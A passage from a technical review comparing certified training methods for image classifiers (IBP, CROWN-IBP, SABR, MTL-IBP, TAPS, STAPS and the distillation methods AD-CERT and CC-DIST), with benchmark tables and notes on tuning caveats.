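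The choice between complete verifiers matters much less. In CTBENCH, MN-BaB and OVAL, a similar verifier, disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and nine at 8/255. Results from papers that used different modern complete verifiers are therefore reasonably comparable if their time limits are similar.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use ever longer time limits to verify a few more images. Even on newer, faster processors, verifying their SABR networks for 2/255 took 52 seconds per image on average, compared with seven for IBP networks.

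### Tuning the simpler methods harder

Poor tuning remained a problem after CTBENCH. Kaulen and colleagues compared methods by their Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. For each method and setting, they ran 300 trials of an automatic search that chose new hyperparameters based on earlier results. They searched much wider ranges than CTBENCH, which had a similar budget of up to 250 evaluations. The hyperparameters included the optimizer, the length of each training phase and the weight on unperturbed images.

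They applied the search to IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, but not to TAPS or STAPS. They say they chose landmark older methods and newer ones that could plausibly count as the best available. This does not explain the omission, since STAPS had tied for first place at 2/255 in CTBENCH and their library, CTRAIN, implements both methods. Computing time may have been a reason. The search on TinyImageNet took 758 hours for IBP and about 1,500 for SABR. TAPS would have needed roughly 3,200, judging by the training times in CTBENCH.

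The table shows Kaulen and colleagues' results beside CTBENCH's figures for TAPS and STAPS, with natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second. Where Kaulen and colleagues list two networks for a method, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Setting | TAPS, CTBENCH | STAPS, CTBENCH | IBP, retuned | CROWN-IBP, retuned | SABR, retuned | MTL-IBP, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
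| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 98.52 / 94.00 | 97.94 / 93.25 | 98.75 / 93.55 | 98.66 / 93.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.64 / 21.58 | 30.63 / 22.31 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 30.82 / 22.20 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

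Plain IBP now matches TAPS's certified accuracy in three of the four settings, and on TinyImageNet its natural accuracy is 3.5 points higher. At 2/255, where IBP falls well short, CROWN-IBP comes within half a point of TAPS's certified accuracy and has higher natural accuracy. CROWN-IBP dates from 2020 and uses no attack. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP benefit from starting with more weight on the ordinary loss and gradually shifting it to the certified loss, a step that later work had dropped.

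The comparison is not equal for TAPS and STAPS, which were never tuned with the wider search. Tuning alone raised SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet from 20.96% in CTBENCH to 28.86%, probably because of the size of its input box. The CTBENCH team never tried a size ratio below the published 0.4, while Kaulen and colleagues allowed anything from 0.001 to 0.5. STAPS starts from the same kind of box, and its ratio in CTBENCH was 0.6. The gap of more than five points between STAPS and MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet may therefore be due more to a large box than to the split between bounded and attacked layers.

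Both teams tuned on the test set, so all of these accuracies are somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues also trained each candidate only once during the search, so some results on the front may be lucky runs. By their half-point threshold for real differences, no method in the table has a clear lead in certified accuracy on MNIST, and only CROWN-IBP clearly trails at 8/255.

### Learning from a robust teacher

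Two papers from 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network that resists attacks well but is very hard to certify. The student has the same architecture and also trains on bounds, so that a verifier can certify it.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the PGD loss in MTL-IBP's weighted sum with a distillation loss. An attack searches for a damaging version of the image, and the student learns to give that version the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unperturbed image. One argument for this is that the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the gap between the true class's logit and the others, while ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger gap.

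CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), instead trains the student to match the teacher's activations just before the last affine layer. It also computes interval bounds on the student's activations and penalizes their distance from the teacher's. This divides the network at the last layer, but the attack still starts from the input and does not search the latent space.

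The next table gives certified accuracies. The CC-DIST figures are averages over six runs, and the others are single runs.

| Setting | Better of TAPS and STAPS, CTBENCH | AD-CERT | CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.52% | 98.53% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.95% | 93.98% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.21% | 65.08% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.25% | 35.84% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 22.31% | 28.19% | 27.61% |

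The AD-CERT paper takes its TAPS and STAPS figures from CTBENCH, so it adds no new evidence about them. On MNIST, AD-CERT leads TAPS by one image at radius 0.1 and three images at radius 0.3. Its lead over STAPS on TinyImageNet is nearly six points, but depends on the same poorly tuned baseline. De Palma trained SABR on TinyImageNet without a teacher and got an average certified accuracy of 26.46% over four runs, again far above the 20.96% in CTBENCH.

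De Palma's comparison with and without a teacher better measures what distillation adds. At 2/255, distillation raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and natural accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. On TinyImageNet, the gains were 1.2 and 2.6 points, respectively. At 8/255, only natural accuracy improved clearly, by about one point. Distillation also raised the natural accuracy of SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. De Palma argues that it can work with any certified training method for ReLU networks, so STAPS might benefit too.

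The two papers are another example of how much results depend on who does the tuning. When the AD-CERT team ran CC-DIST with their own teacher and AD-CERT's settings, its certified accuracy was 59.80% at 2/255 and 23.57% on TinyImageNet, four to five points below De Palma's averages. The team acknowledges that more tuning could narrow the gap.

### Is the split worth its cost?

The case for the simpler losses is strong. SABR and MTL-IBP need neither a split point nor a gradient connector, and adding classes does not increase the compute they need relative to standard IBP training. MTL-IBP is also easier to adjust, because its weight α varies training smoothly between PGD and IBP. The TAPS split can move only by whole layers, and the TAPS loss includes the IBP factor wherever the split is. With thorough tuning, a simpler method has matched or beaten both TAPS and STAPS in every setting that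 Kaulen and colleagues examined.

They did not examine MNIST at 0.1, where the evidence that splitting leads is still strongest. TAPS had the highest average there in CTBENCH, and AD-CERT's single run matched it. But there is little room for improvement on this problem. The TAPS network failed on 148 test images, and all six methods failed on 93 of those. TAPS led SABR by eight images but took twice as long to train.

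On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, STAPS matches MTL-IBP on certified accuracy and takes about as long to train and certify, but its natural accuracy is two points lower, which makes it a worse choice. At 8/255, STAPS has the highest average certified accuracy in CTBENCH, but its lead of 0.09 points is well within the variation between runs, and it took 27.5 hours to train, compared with 6.1 for MTL-IBP.
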